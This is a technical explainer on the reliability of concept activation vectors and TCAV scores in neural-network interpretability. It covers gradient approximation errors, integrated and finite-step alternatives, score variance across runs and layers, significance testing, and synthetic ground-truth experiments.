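The most systematic measurements come from research on language models. Activation patching replaces the activations of one component, such as an attention head, with its activations on a different prompt, and records the change in the output. Attribution patching saves a lot of computing time by estimating that change as the gradient multiplied by the difference in activations.

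*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the two methods in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of the gradient estimate was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from curvature in the layers after the component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation with the error (0.04), so inspecting the layer where a gradient was taken does not show how far to trust it.

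Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate and treating a high ratio as a warning sign. For a step of 1 in the $t - t^2$ example, the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. When the ratio is near 1 or above, the error may be about as large as the estimate or larger, and even the sign may be wrong. In one model, flagging components with a threshold of 0.3 identified 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors.

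This warning sign is of little use for the ReLU image classifiers on which people usually run TCAV, because the logit has no curvature inside a linear region. In the $4\min(t,1)$ example, an input at $t = 0.5$ has a slope of 4 and a curvature of zero, so the gradient looks reliable, but a step of 2 raises the logit by 2 instead of the 8 expected from the slope.

Other results are more favorable to gradients. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) pushed the activations of a small transformer along combinations of directions and compared the responses with gradient predictions. The predictions had an $R^2$ (the share of variation they account for) of 0.943 at a step size of 5 and 0.818 at a step size of 8, where saturation made the real responses smaller than predicted. Multiplying every prediction by one fitted factor raised the $R^2$ at step size 8 to 0.960. An error of this kind wouldn't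 change a TCAV score, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive factor doesn't change any signs.

The errors can also be very uneven. In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The most direct evidence on whether gradients get the sign of an effect right is in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which switched off single learned features in language models. Gradients predicted the sign of the real effect far more often than probes (classifiers trained on the activations) did.

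It seems reasonable to trust a gradient's sign more than its size, and to expect bad failures in a minority of cases. But these experiments changed single components or features, or combinations of a few dozen directions, in language models. A step along a CAV changes a whole layer at once, usually in an image classifier, and its effect could be easier or harder to predict.

### Averaging the slope along a path

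One remedy is to use slopes from many points instead of one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan did this in 2017 with a method called integrated gradients. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that is supposed to carry no information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies each entry by the distance that the corresponding part of the input has moved:

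$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

These values add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For the saturated input at $t = 2$, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 4, the full drop in output when the concept is removed.

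Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combine this idea with TCAV. For an input with activations $a$, a baseline with activations $a'$ and a CAV $v$ of length one, they define the integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) as

$$\text{ICS} = \big[(a - a') \cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha .$$

The first factor is how much more of the concept the input has than the baseline, and the second is the average conceptual sensitivity along the path. Here $h_k$ is the probability of the class, not its logit. Schrouff and colleagues describe a whole class by averaging the ICS over its inputs instead of counting signs.

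The ICS estimates how much this input's amount of the concept contributed, compared with the baseline's amount, while conceptual sensitivity is the effect of adding slightly more of the concept. With a fixed baseline, reversing the CAV flips the sign of both factors in the ICS, so the ICS stays the same.

### What the baseline does to the result

Schrouff and colleagues try plain black and plain white images, random noise, average images, and the nearest activations on the network's decision boundary. Images meant to be neutral can still produce a confident prediction. A network they trained to distinguish vertical bars from horizontal ones gave a plain white image a 100% probability of being a vertical bar.

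They also propose two baselines that remove the concept. The "concept-forgetting" baseline is $a' = a - \lambda v$, a step of chosen length backwards along the CAV. The "concept-occluding" baseline moves the input back to the boundary of the linear classifier, where it no longer favours "concept" over "comparison". In both cases the whole path runs along the CAV, and completeness reduces the formula to

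$$\text{ICS} = h_k(a) - h_k(a') ,$$

which is simply the drop in probability after removing the concept from the activations. No integral is necessary.

The bars were red or green, and colour was irrelevant to the network that classified orientation. Changing a bar's colour changed the output by only 0.0011 on average. Colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers, while its ICS was close to 0 and that of orientation was about +0.5 or −0.5. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a second network to classify colour. For each concept, they subtracted its score in the network trained on the other concept from its score in the network trained on it. For TCAV this difference should be 0.5, because the score should be 1 in the network trained on the concept and 0.5 in the other. Over two concepts and three layers, the median difference was 0 in three cases, 0.93 in one and 1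 in two, and five of the six 95% intervals ran from 0 to 1. For ICS with a black baseline, the medians were between 0.33 and 0.56, and no interval was wider than 0.18.

This is a clear improvement, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from the path. ICS replaces the slope at one point with an average along a path, but it also replaces the count of signs with a mean. Schrouff and colleagues report that the plain sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, so taking their mean would have separated the concepts to some extent without the path.

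The size of an ICS depends heavily on the baseline. In a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, the same kind of difference at the last layer was 0.73 to 0.92 with the concept-forgetting baseline, 0.15 to 0.21 with a black image, and 0.03 to 0.06 with the undecided baseline. The concept-forgetting result also depends on $\lambda$, since a small $\lambda$ gives every concept a score near zero and a large one makes every direction look relevant. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a simulated fly visual system, found a similar pattern for other gradient methods. The important connections ranked highly under any baseline, but effect sizes were meaningful only for the replacement the method assumed.

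For the last layer of a two-class network with the undecided baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive a simple formula:

$$\text{ICS} = \cos^2\theta \,\,(p - 0.5) ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the CAV and the network's own weight vector and $p$ is the probability of the class. The squared cosine is 0.97 at 10 degrees and 0.0003 at 89 degrees, so a nearly perpendicular CAV no longer gets the top score. But a poorly estimated CAV also makes a relevant concept look irrelevant. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of training examples per activation from 30 to 0.1, the difference for the bars fell from 45% to 15%.

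For the class "basketball" in a standard image classifier, Schrouff and colleagues found TCAV scores of 1 for the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.91 for the players' race and 0.85 for their gender. But the ICS for race and gender was indistinguishable from that of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. They warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased. Their linear classifier for race was also only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game concepts, so a poor CAV may partly explain the low ICS for race.

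They also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Those who saw no explanations were right 69% of the time, those who saw class-level explanations 65%, and those who also saw the ICS values for each picture 82%.

### When averaging adds little

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, also integrate gradients in a layer's activations, but they use the logit and start from activations of zero. In a ReLU network without constant terms, integrating would make no difference, because scaling the activations up or down would never switch a ReLU on or off, and the gradient would be the same at every point between zero and the input. Real networks do have constant terms (the 1 in $\text{ReLU}(1 - t)$ is what makes the first example saturate), but these may not change the result much. *Feature Attribution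 from First Principles* (2025) points to theory and experiments in which integrated gradients behaved much like the plain gradient multiplied by the input in deep ReLU networks.

The number of points on the path matters too. Zhang and Wang found that integrated gradients with ten points reduced the error from 18% to 3% on one GPT-2 task, but only from 69% to 64% on a factual task with another model. They estimate that a single task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

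Counting signs at many points instead of one would not help much either. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the gradient's sign can change along the path. Among the path methods it tested, the best explanations came from those that ignored the gradient's sign at each point and kept only the sign of the change in output.

### Taking a finite step

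Pfau and colleagues do without the gradient. They add a step of length $\alpha$ along the CAV to the activations, run the rest of the network and record the change in the probability of the class:

$$s(x) = p_k(a + \alpha v) - p_k(a) .$$

The score for a class is the fraction of its inputs for which this change is zero or positive, minus 0.5. ICS with the concept-forgetting baseline is the same calculation with a backward step. The direction matters, as zebra D showed. A forward step of any length has no effect for an input on the flat part of $4\min(t,1)$, so a forward step accounts for curvature ahead of the input but not saturation behind it.

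Pfau and colleagues also replace the t-test. They shuffle the labels of the concept examples, train a CAV on the shuffled data, compute its score, and repeat this up to 500 times. The p-value is the fraction of these scores that are at least as far from zero as the score obtained with the original labels.

Pfau and colleagues' main benchmark uses pictures of lymph node tissue. They raised the contrast of the cancerous samples so that a network could learn to treat contrast as a sign of cancer, then measured the true effect on each image by changing its contrast by 3%. For pairs of images, the finite step correctly identified the one with the larger effect 92% of the time, while conceptual sensitivity did so 45% of the time, no better than guessing. They conclude that the gradient approximation fails even for small changes.

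Their own test of step sizes suggests a different explanation. The last column gives the chance that an image with a large true effect gets a higher score than one with a small effect.

| Step size | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order | Large effect ranked above small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% | 0.94 |

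At this layer, the figure in the last column was 0.55 for TCAV and 0.93 for a step of only 0.1. The average change grows in direct proportion to the step from 0.1 to 10, so the slope of the probability would presumably have done almost as well as the short step. Much of the gain over TCAV probably comes from the difference in what the two methods measure. Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV's measure as the cosine similarity of the gradient and the CAV, which would ignore the gradient's length. The true effects were changes in the network's predictions, which the finite step also measures. TCAV did better at three deeper layers, with figures of 0.65 to 0.70, but the finite step still beat it at each.

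Results were weaker on a second benchmark, with textures pasted onto pictures of clothing, where the finite step put 64% of pairs in the right order and TCAV put 53%. Pfau and colleagues attribute this to the other assumption, that a single direction can represent a concept, which a longer step doesn't correct. Depending on the layer, a single direction captured only 24 to 44% of what a change of texture did to the activations, compared with 37 to 84% for contrast in the tissue images.

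The new significance test made more difference than the step. Pfau and colleagues chose a class and a set of concepts that seemed unrelated, great white sharks and textures, and counted how often each method reported a significant effect. TCAV with its t-test did so in 100% of cases. Changing only the sensitivity measure, by using the step, lowered this to 93%, and changing only the test lowered it to 60%. Changing both lowered it to 13%, or to zero with a correction for multiple tests. These results are false positives only if the network ignores texture when it recognizes sharks, which nobody has checked.

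The step size is a free choice, like the baseline. Pfau and colleagues recommend one that changes probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1. Erramilli derives a bound that shows why very large and very small steps are both bad. The error from curvature grows with the step, while dividing by a very small step magnifies any error in the measured outputs. The choice hardly mattered for the tissue images, but it changed the score for the five zebras from 0.8 to 0.4.

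### Activations that no input produces

Moving each of the five zebras back by 5 subtracts (3, 4) from its activations. Zebra A goes from (5, 1) to (2, −3), and the other four also end up with a negative activation. If the layer ends in a ReLU, as many do, no photograph can produce negative activations, even though the formula for the logit still returns a number for them.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that altered activations often differ from natural ones, across a wide range of intervention methods. The difference is harmless if the later layers don't respond to it. It is "pernicious" if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't, because the output may then change as the researcher expected, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network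 there is no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Researchers can check whether altered activations are still close to normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered activations with the originals and found cosine similarities above 0.99 and lengths between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, about as much as activations vary naturally between trials. With a CAV, researchers can also limit the step so that $v \cdot a$ stays within the range found in real photographs. Neither check is conclusive, because each activation may be normal on its own while the combination never occurs, for example if the stripes change but the activations that usually vary with them do not.

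The original TCAV score has the advantage of largely avoiding this problem, because an infinitesimal step stays next to a real input. But the step can still point in a direction in which real inputs never vary. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no input corresponding to their concept-removing baselines. They also moved activations to the mirror-image position on the other side of the concept boundary, and found that an image that looked identical to the original could produce the new activations. The move reversed the linear classifier's classification of the concept but did not change the network's prediction.

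## How much the score varies between runs and layers

Two people who run TCAV on the same network, with the same striped pictures and zebra photographs, will usually get different scores because they draw different random comparison pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a concept that scores 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. On the usual reading, the concept supports the class in the first run and is irrelevant in the second. Using more comparison pictures stabilises the CAV, but it stabilises the score less than one might expect.

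### More comparison examples

The effect on the CAV is easiest to work out for the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the comparison examples from those of the concept examples. If the concept examples stay the same, only the comparison average changes between runs. The average of $N$ independent draws has $1/N$ of the variance of a single draw. Adding up the variances of all the CAV's entries therefore gives

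$$\text{Var}(\text{CAV}) = \frac{1}{N} \times \text{(total variance of one random picture's activations)} .$$

Using ten times as many comparison pictures cuts the variance of the CAV's entries to a tenth. The variance of any one photograph's conceptual sensitivity also falls to a tenth, because the sensitivity is a sum of those entries weighted by the photograph's gradient, which is fixed.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that logistic regression and linear support vector machines follow the same $1/N$ law as $N$ grows, given some technical assumptions. For logistic regression, the main one is that the CAV settles towards a fixed direction at all. They then tested the law on four kinds of data:

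- photographs, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted"
- a table of census records, with a small network that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 and the concepts "male" and "female"
- film reviews, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts
- pictures paired with text, using the models CLIP and LLaVA

One experiment varied $N$ from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs in each setting, measured how much the CAVs differed, and repeated the procedure ten times.

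They conclude that the variance of CAVs falls roughly as $1/N$ for every kind of data and every classifier, but their fitted curves show an exception. For one layer of the image network ResNet-50, the variance of logistic regression CAVs follows $7.71/N + 0.10$, which falls from 0.87 at $N = 10$ to 0.13 at $N = 300$. For support vector machines, the default classifier in the original TCAV code, the curve is $3.01/N + 0.49$, which falls only from 0.79 to 0.50. One possible reason is that this classifier's training procedure is itself random, which more pictures wouldn't change.

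### Votes that keep flipping

The score adds another difficulty, because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues analyse this for a single photograph. Let $\mu$ be its true sensitivity, meaning the average over all the CAVs that one might have drawn. With a CAV from $N$ examples, the measured sensitivity is approximately normally distributed around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The photograph's vote is 1 if the measured sensitivity is above zero, which happens with probability

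$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A vote that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. If $\mu = 0$, then $p = \Phi(0) = 1/2$ and the variance is 1/4, whatever $N$ is. More examples bring the measured sensitivity closer to zero, but it still falls above or below zero equally often. No quantity between 0 and 1 can have a larger variance than this.

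Sensitivities close to zero behave differently from sensitivities of exactly zero. The formula gives these variances for a single vote:

| $\mu/\sigma$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 300$ | $N = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |

A photograph with $\mu/\sigma = 0.05$ looks almost like a coin flip up to $N = 100$, but with enough examples its vote settles. A permanent plateau requires photographs whose gradient is exactly perpendicular to the direction on which the CAVs converge, and there is no obvious reason for an ordinary network to have many of these. (If the gradient itself is zero, the vote is always 0 and doesn't vary.)

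The score averages the signs of many photographs' sensitivities, but averaging reduces the variance less than it would if the signs were independent, because every photograph in a run shares the same CAV. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra photographs have a true sensitivity of zero and the other 80 never change sign. The score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 if the 20 flipped independently, and 0.10 if they all flipped together.

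Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often fell at first and then levelled off, and they attribute this largely to photographs with sensitivities near zero. How much instability remains depends strongly on the classifier. They fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the variance of the score, so the square root of $b$ estimates the standard deviation that would remain with unlimited comparison examples:

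| Network and layer | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

For photographs, the remaining scatter is small enough to ignore in most uses. For the film reviews it can be considerable, and for the income network with support vector machines it was between 0.23 and 0.31, so a single run is almost worthless. With the difference of means, hardly any scatter remained in the networks in the table. If photographs near zero were the whole explanation, they would probably cause scatter with this method too, although its CAVs point in somewhat different directions. Part of the plateau for support vector machines probably comes from the CAV, which had not settled either.

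### The choice of classifier

Martin's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), had already recommended the difference of means as the best way to reduce the variance of TCAV scores. Aslam and colleagues compared this method with support vector machines on a larger scale, using three image networks on four image datasets and one language model on toxic comments. The table gives the average standard deviations of the scores.

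| Network | Data | Difference of means | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Skin lesions | 0.111 | 0.268 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| ResNet-50 | Synthetic shapes | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| DenseNet-121 | Skin lesions | 0.229 | 0.314 |
| Inception v3 | Synthetic shapes | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| RoBERTa | Toxic comments | 0.000 | 0.162 |

The difference of means had the lower standard deviation in 11 of the 13 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the synthetic shapes, where the difference of means also had higher average p-values (0.051 against 0.031 for ResNet-50). Aslam and colleagues say the difference of means usually varies less because a mean depends on all the examples, while a support vector machine depends mainly on the few closest to its boundary, which change with every draw.

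A method that returned the same arbitrary direction every time would have a standard deviation of zero, so low variance doesn't show that a CAV points towards the intended concept. The difference of means is the sensible default for reproducibility, but its accuracy needs separate evidence.

### A smooth vote

Schnoor and colleagues address the flipping votes with α-TCAV, which replaces the vote of 0 or 1 with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the photograph's conceptual sensitivity and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity of zero gives a vote of 1/2, a large positive sensitivity gives a vote near 1, and a large negative one gives a vote near 0. The method approaches ordinary TCAV as $\alpha$ grows, and every vote approaches 1/2 as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. Martin had considered a cruder remedy for noisy votes, a threshold on the sensitivities.

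For a whole class, they choose $\alpha$ separately for each photograph. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of that photograph's sensitivity across CAVs. The smooth vote is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S}{\tau}\right),$$

and they recommend two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one and no prior opinion about its value. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the vote has the same expected value as the average vote from $s$ separate runs that share the same total number of examples, but needs only one CAV.

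Suppose that in the worked example with five zebras, each of the CAV's two entries varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $\tau$ for each zebra is 0.2 times the length of that zebra's gradient.

| Zebra | $S$ | $\tau$ | Hard vote | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 1/2$ (five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
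| C | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| E | −2.4 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Zebra D no longer counts as a full vote for stripes, which is an improvement. But the smooth vote measures confidence in the sign of an effect, not its size. With enough examples, $\tau$ becomes so small that even the earlier concept A, with a sensitivity of +0.01 on every photograph, would score almost 1.

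Neither setting removes the problem of the neutral photograph, whose true sensitivity is zero. For such a photograph, $S/\tau$ has a standard normal distribution for every $N$, so more data doesn't reduce the variance of the vote. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the variance of a hard vote. With $\kappa = 1/2$, the variance is about 0.032, compared with 0.05 for the average of five hard votes. Holding $\alpha$ fixed as $N$ grows would make the variance vanish, but $\alpha$ would then be an arbitrary number that depends on the layer's units.

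Schnoor and colleagues tested all this on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. They trained three networks and examined ten attributes and ten species with 40, 160 and 400 examples. They redrew the CAVs 250 times in each setting and used five runs for the multi-run score. To check the votes, they computed reference CAVs from separate pictures.

The setting $\kappa = 1/2$ closely reproduced the mean of the multi-run score and had the lowest variance of the four methods, while ordinary TCAV had the highest. The variance of the class score fell with more examples for every method, even ordinary TCAV, though more slowly than $1/N$. This fits the idea that exactly neutral photographs are rare. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so ordinary TCAV gives much the same answer about which attributes score highest for a species.

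The experiment's results also depended on the choice of examples. The pooled reference CAV came from the difference between all the birds with an attribute and all those without it, so it partly reflected which species have the attribute. The balanced reference CAV came from comparing birds within each species and then averaging over species. The two often gave considerably different counts of photographs with positive sensitivities. Setting $\kappa = 1$ predicted the signs best for the pooled CAV, but $\kappa = 1/2$ was generally more robust for the balanced one, so a probability that is well calibrated for one version of a concept can be overconfident for another.

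### One CAV or several?

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the available random pictures, say 2,000, among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. When they did this with the image network, the variance of the average fell in proportion to the number of runs, even though each CAV came from fewer pictures. They recommend a single large set only when the CAV itself is needed, for instance to steer a model. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend training one CAV on all the data and using smooth votes.

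Their formulas show the drawback of splitting the data. The next table compares the hard vote from one CAV with the average vote from five CAVs that divide the same data among them. The first column gives the photograph's true sensitivity, in standard deviations of the single CAV's sensitivity.

| True sensitivity | Mean, one CAV | Mean, five CAVs | Variance, one CAV | Variance, five CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
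| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.134 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

Splitting greatly reduces the variance for photographs whose sensitivity is near zero. It also pulls every vote towards 1/2, because the smaller sets produce noisier CAVs, and it increases the variance for photographs whose sensitivity is more than about 1.8 standard deviations from zero. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how many of the class's sensitivities are near zero.

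The smooth vote with $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ avoids part of this trade-off. Schnoor and colleagues prove that it equals the expected multi-run score given the CAV from all the data. It averages out the randomness added by dividing the pictures into batches, so its variance can't be larger than that of the multi-run score, but it has the same bias towards 1/2. The proof assumes normally distributed CAVs with a known covariance, which an analyst would have to estimate.

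The dispute matters less in practice because random photographs are easy to get. An analyst who can draw a fresh set of 300 for each of 30 runs doesn't have to split one set among them. Concept examples are scarcer. The original method uses all of them in every run, but the multi-run method that Schnoor and colleagues criticise divides them among the runs too, which makes splitting a bigger drawback.

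Having few concept examples also adds uncertainty that the usual repeated runs can't reveal. For the difference of means, the variance of the CAV has one part that shrinks with the number of comparison examples and another that shrinks with the number of concept examples. With 50 striped pictures, 1,000 random ones and equally scattered activations in both sets, the two parts are in the ratio 1/1,000 to 1/50, so about 95% of the variance comes from the choice of striped pictures. Thirty runs with the same 50 striped pictures could give almost identical scores, while a different 50 might give another score. The smooth vote can account for this by including both parts of the variance in $\tau$. With hard votes, one could redraw the concept examples as well as the comparison examples, for instance by sampling from them with replacement. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept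 examples, larger sets generally gave more stable CAVs and sensitivities for all four kinds of data, but the stability of the score improved less predictably.

### Disagreement between layers

The analyst also has to choose a layer, and no amount of averaging over runs removes the effect of that choice. Nicolson and colleagues ask when CAVs from two layers would mean the same thing to the network. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the layers. Adding the first CAV to the earlier activations $a$ should then have the same effect as adding the second CAV to the later ones:

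$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every input.}$$

Adding $v_1$ to the input of $f$ can provably change the output by the same vector $v_2$ for every input only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats after every step of $v_1$. A ReLU does not meet this condition. Adding 1 to its input raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, but leaves the output at 0 if the input was −3, so no single $v_2$ fits both cases.

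By the chain rule, an infinitesimal step along the earlier layer's CAV changes a photograph's logit by the same amount as the step it causes in the later layer. The direction of that later step can differ between photographs, but the linear classifier trained at the later layer gives one direction for all of them. TCAV scores at the two layers can therefore differ, because they measure the same network's response to two different directions, both labeled "striped".

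To find out how often this matters, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers had a score above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is

$$\left|\,2 \times (\text{share of layers above the random average}) - 1\,\right| .$$

With four layers, the agreement score is 1 if all four are on the same side, 0.5 if one disagrees, and 0 if they split evenly. If each layer's side were a coin flip, the agreement score would average 0.375. Its mean was 0.841 for Elements, a set of synthetic images, and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The layers split evenly in 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, and the agreement score was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14%, respectively.

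Agreement is therefore common, but scores can differ between layers even when the CAVs are accurate. In Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. In the ImageNet network, "striped" seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at the last layer tested, but the classes seemed insensitive to it at earlier layers. The accuracy for stripes was above 96% at all of these layers. Testing only one layer would not have revealed the disagreement in either case.

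In a network that classifies skin lesions, a ruler in the picture counted for "malignant" at one layer and against it at another. This contradiction is weaker evidence because one of the two layers was the final block, where the affine theorem implies that each CAV's score can only be 0 or 1.

Aslam and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the last few layers, and propose using the penultimate layer as a quick substitute for the others. They measured each layer's agreement with the penultimate layer, usually the average-pooling layer, as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' scores. With the difference of means, agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers further back.

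An agreement of 0.75 is modest, because agreement is already 0.5 when the penultimate score is 0 or 1 and the other layer always scores 0.5. Some of the perfect agreement also follows from algebra. In ResNet and Inception, only average pooling separates the final block from the penultimate layer. Subtracting the averages before or after pooling gives the same result, so the difference of means must give the same score at both layers when the pictures are the same.

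There were also clear failures. These are agreement figures with the penultimate layer:

| Network and data | Layer | Difference of means | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, celebrity portraits | last dense layer | 0.200 | 0.515 |
| DenseNet-121, celebrity portraits | one layer earlier | 0.999 | 0.711 |
| Inception v3, synthetic shapes | Mixed_6e | 0.237 | 0.467 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | layer4.1 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
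| ResNet-50, ImageNet | layer3.4 | 0.244 | 0.443 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | layer 11 | 1.000 | 0.558 |

An agreement of 0.2 means that the two layers produced nearly opposite results. On ImageNet, results usually agreed more across layers with support vector machines than with the difference of means. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means, the simpler method, may find a worse direction for complex data, and they recommend support vector machines for such data. But they tested only one concept on ImageNet, stripes, so their results don't show which classifier is better in general.

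It seems best to test several layers, leave out those where the score can only be 0 or 1, and report all the results. If the results conflict between layers, a claim like "the network is sensitive to stripes" is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the layer.

### What the significance test can establish

The usual safeguard against unstable scores is the t-test that Kim and colleagues proposed, which asks whether the average over many runs differs from 0.5. Suppose 500 runs have a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Then

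$$t = \frac{0.53 - 0.5}{0.2/\sqrt{500}} \approx 3.4 ,$$

and the p-value is about 0.001. The concept easily passes, even with the Bonferroni correction. With 30 runs and the same mean and standard deviation, $t$ would be 0.8 and the concept would fail.

The network is the same in both cases, and only the number of runs differs. With enough runs, any average other than exactly 0.5 will pass the test, so a low p-value from 500 runs is little evidence that the concept matters. Reporting the mean with its 95% interval, here about 0.51 to 0.55, would be more informative. A concept that fails the test may still matter, since strong effects in opposite directions can average 0.5.

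The test also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all share the same concept examples and zebra photographs, and their comparison sets may overlap. With 50 comparison pictures per run, 500 runs need 25,000 pictures, so each picture in a pool of 1,000 would appear in about 25 runs. The p-value then applies to this pool and these striped pictures, and may greatly overstate the evidence that the result would hold for a new collection.

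The baseline of 0.5 is also questionable, because photographs with a gradient of zero count as negative for every direction, which pulls the average for random directions below 0.5. The earlier concept D scored 0.30 because 60 of its 100 sensitivities were zero. If the gradients of those 60 photographs are zero, random directions average only 0.2, so concept D is above the baseline even though its score is below 0.5.

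Scores from CAVs trained on random pictures can also be biased. Suppose an analyst uses one random set as the pretend concept and trains 30 CAVs against 30 other random sets. If the pretend concept happens to include many dogs, all 30 CAVs will point partly towards dogs, and their average score could be well above or below 0.5. Pairing many random sets with each other reduces this bias, but may not remove it entirely if the number of sets is limited.

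Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which they train on pairs of random sets. They use 30 CAVs per concept and Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, with a threshold of 0.01. They measure the random average at each layer instead of assuming it is 0.5, although it was often very close to that. This corrects the baseline for zeros and for any bias in the random sets. The result still depends on sample size, because enough runs will make any difference between the two averages significant.

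Comparing the concept's score with the whole spread of random scores works better. If random CAVs score 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their scores are roughly normally distributed, about 46% of them score above 0.53. A concept that scores 0.53 is therefore unremarkable, even if many runs give the same result. The label-shuffling test of Pfau and colleagues works this way. Adding more shuffles makes its p-value more precise but doesn't move it towards zero.

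Even a good test of this kind shows only that the direction between two sets of pictures affects the logit more than a meaningless direction does. If the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the comparison pictures are outdoor scenes, the concept could pass because of the fabric or the camera distance rather than the stripes.

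## Experiments in which the right answer is known

With ordinary photographs, an analyst rarely knows for certain what the network relies on. Some researchers have therefore built their own data so that they know what the network has to rely on and can check the TCAV score against it.

### Captions in the pictures

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their original paper. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different amount of caption noise. With no noise, a picture of a cab always contained the word "cab". With 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures. With 100% noise, the captions were useless for telling the classes apart.

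A network trained on such pictures could learn to recognise the cucumber, read the word, or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. If the accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the image. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts, "image" and "caption". The examples for "image" were the pictures of the class, and those for "caption" were captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

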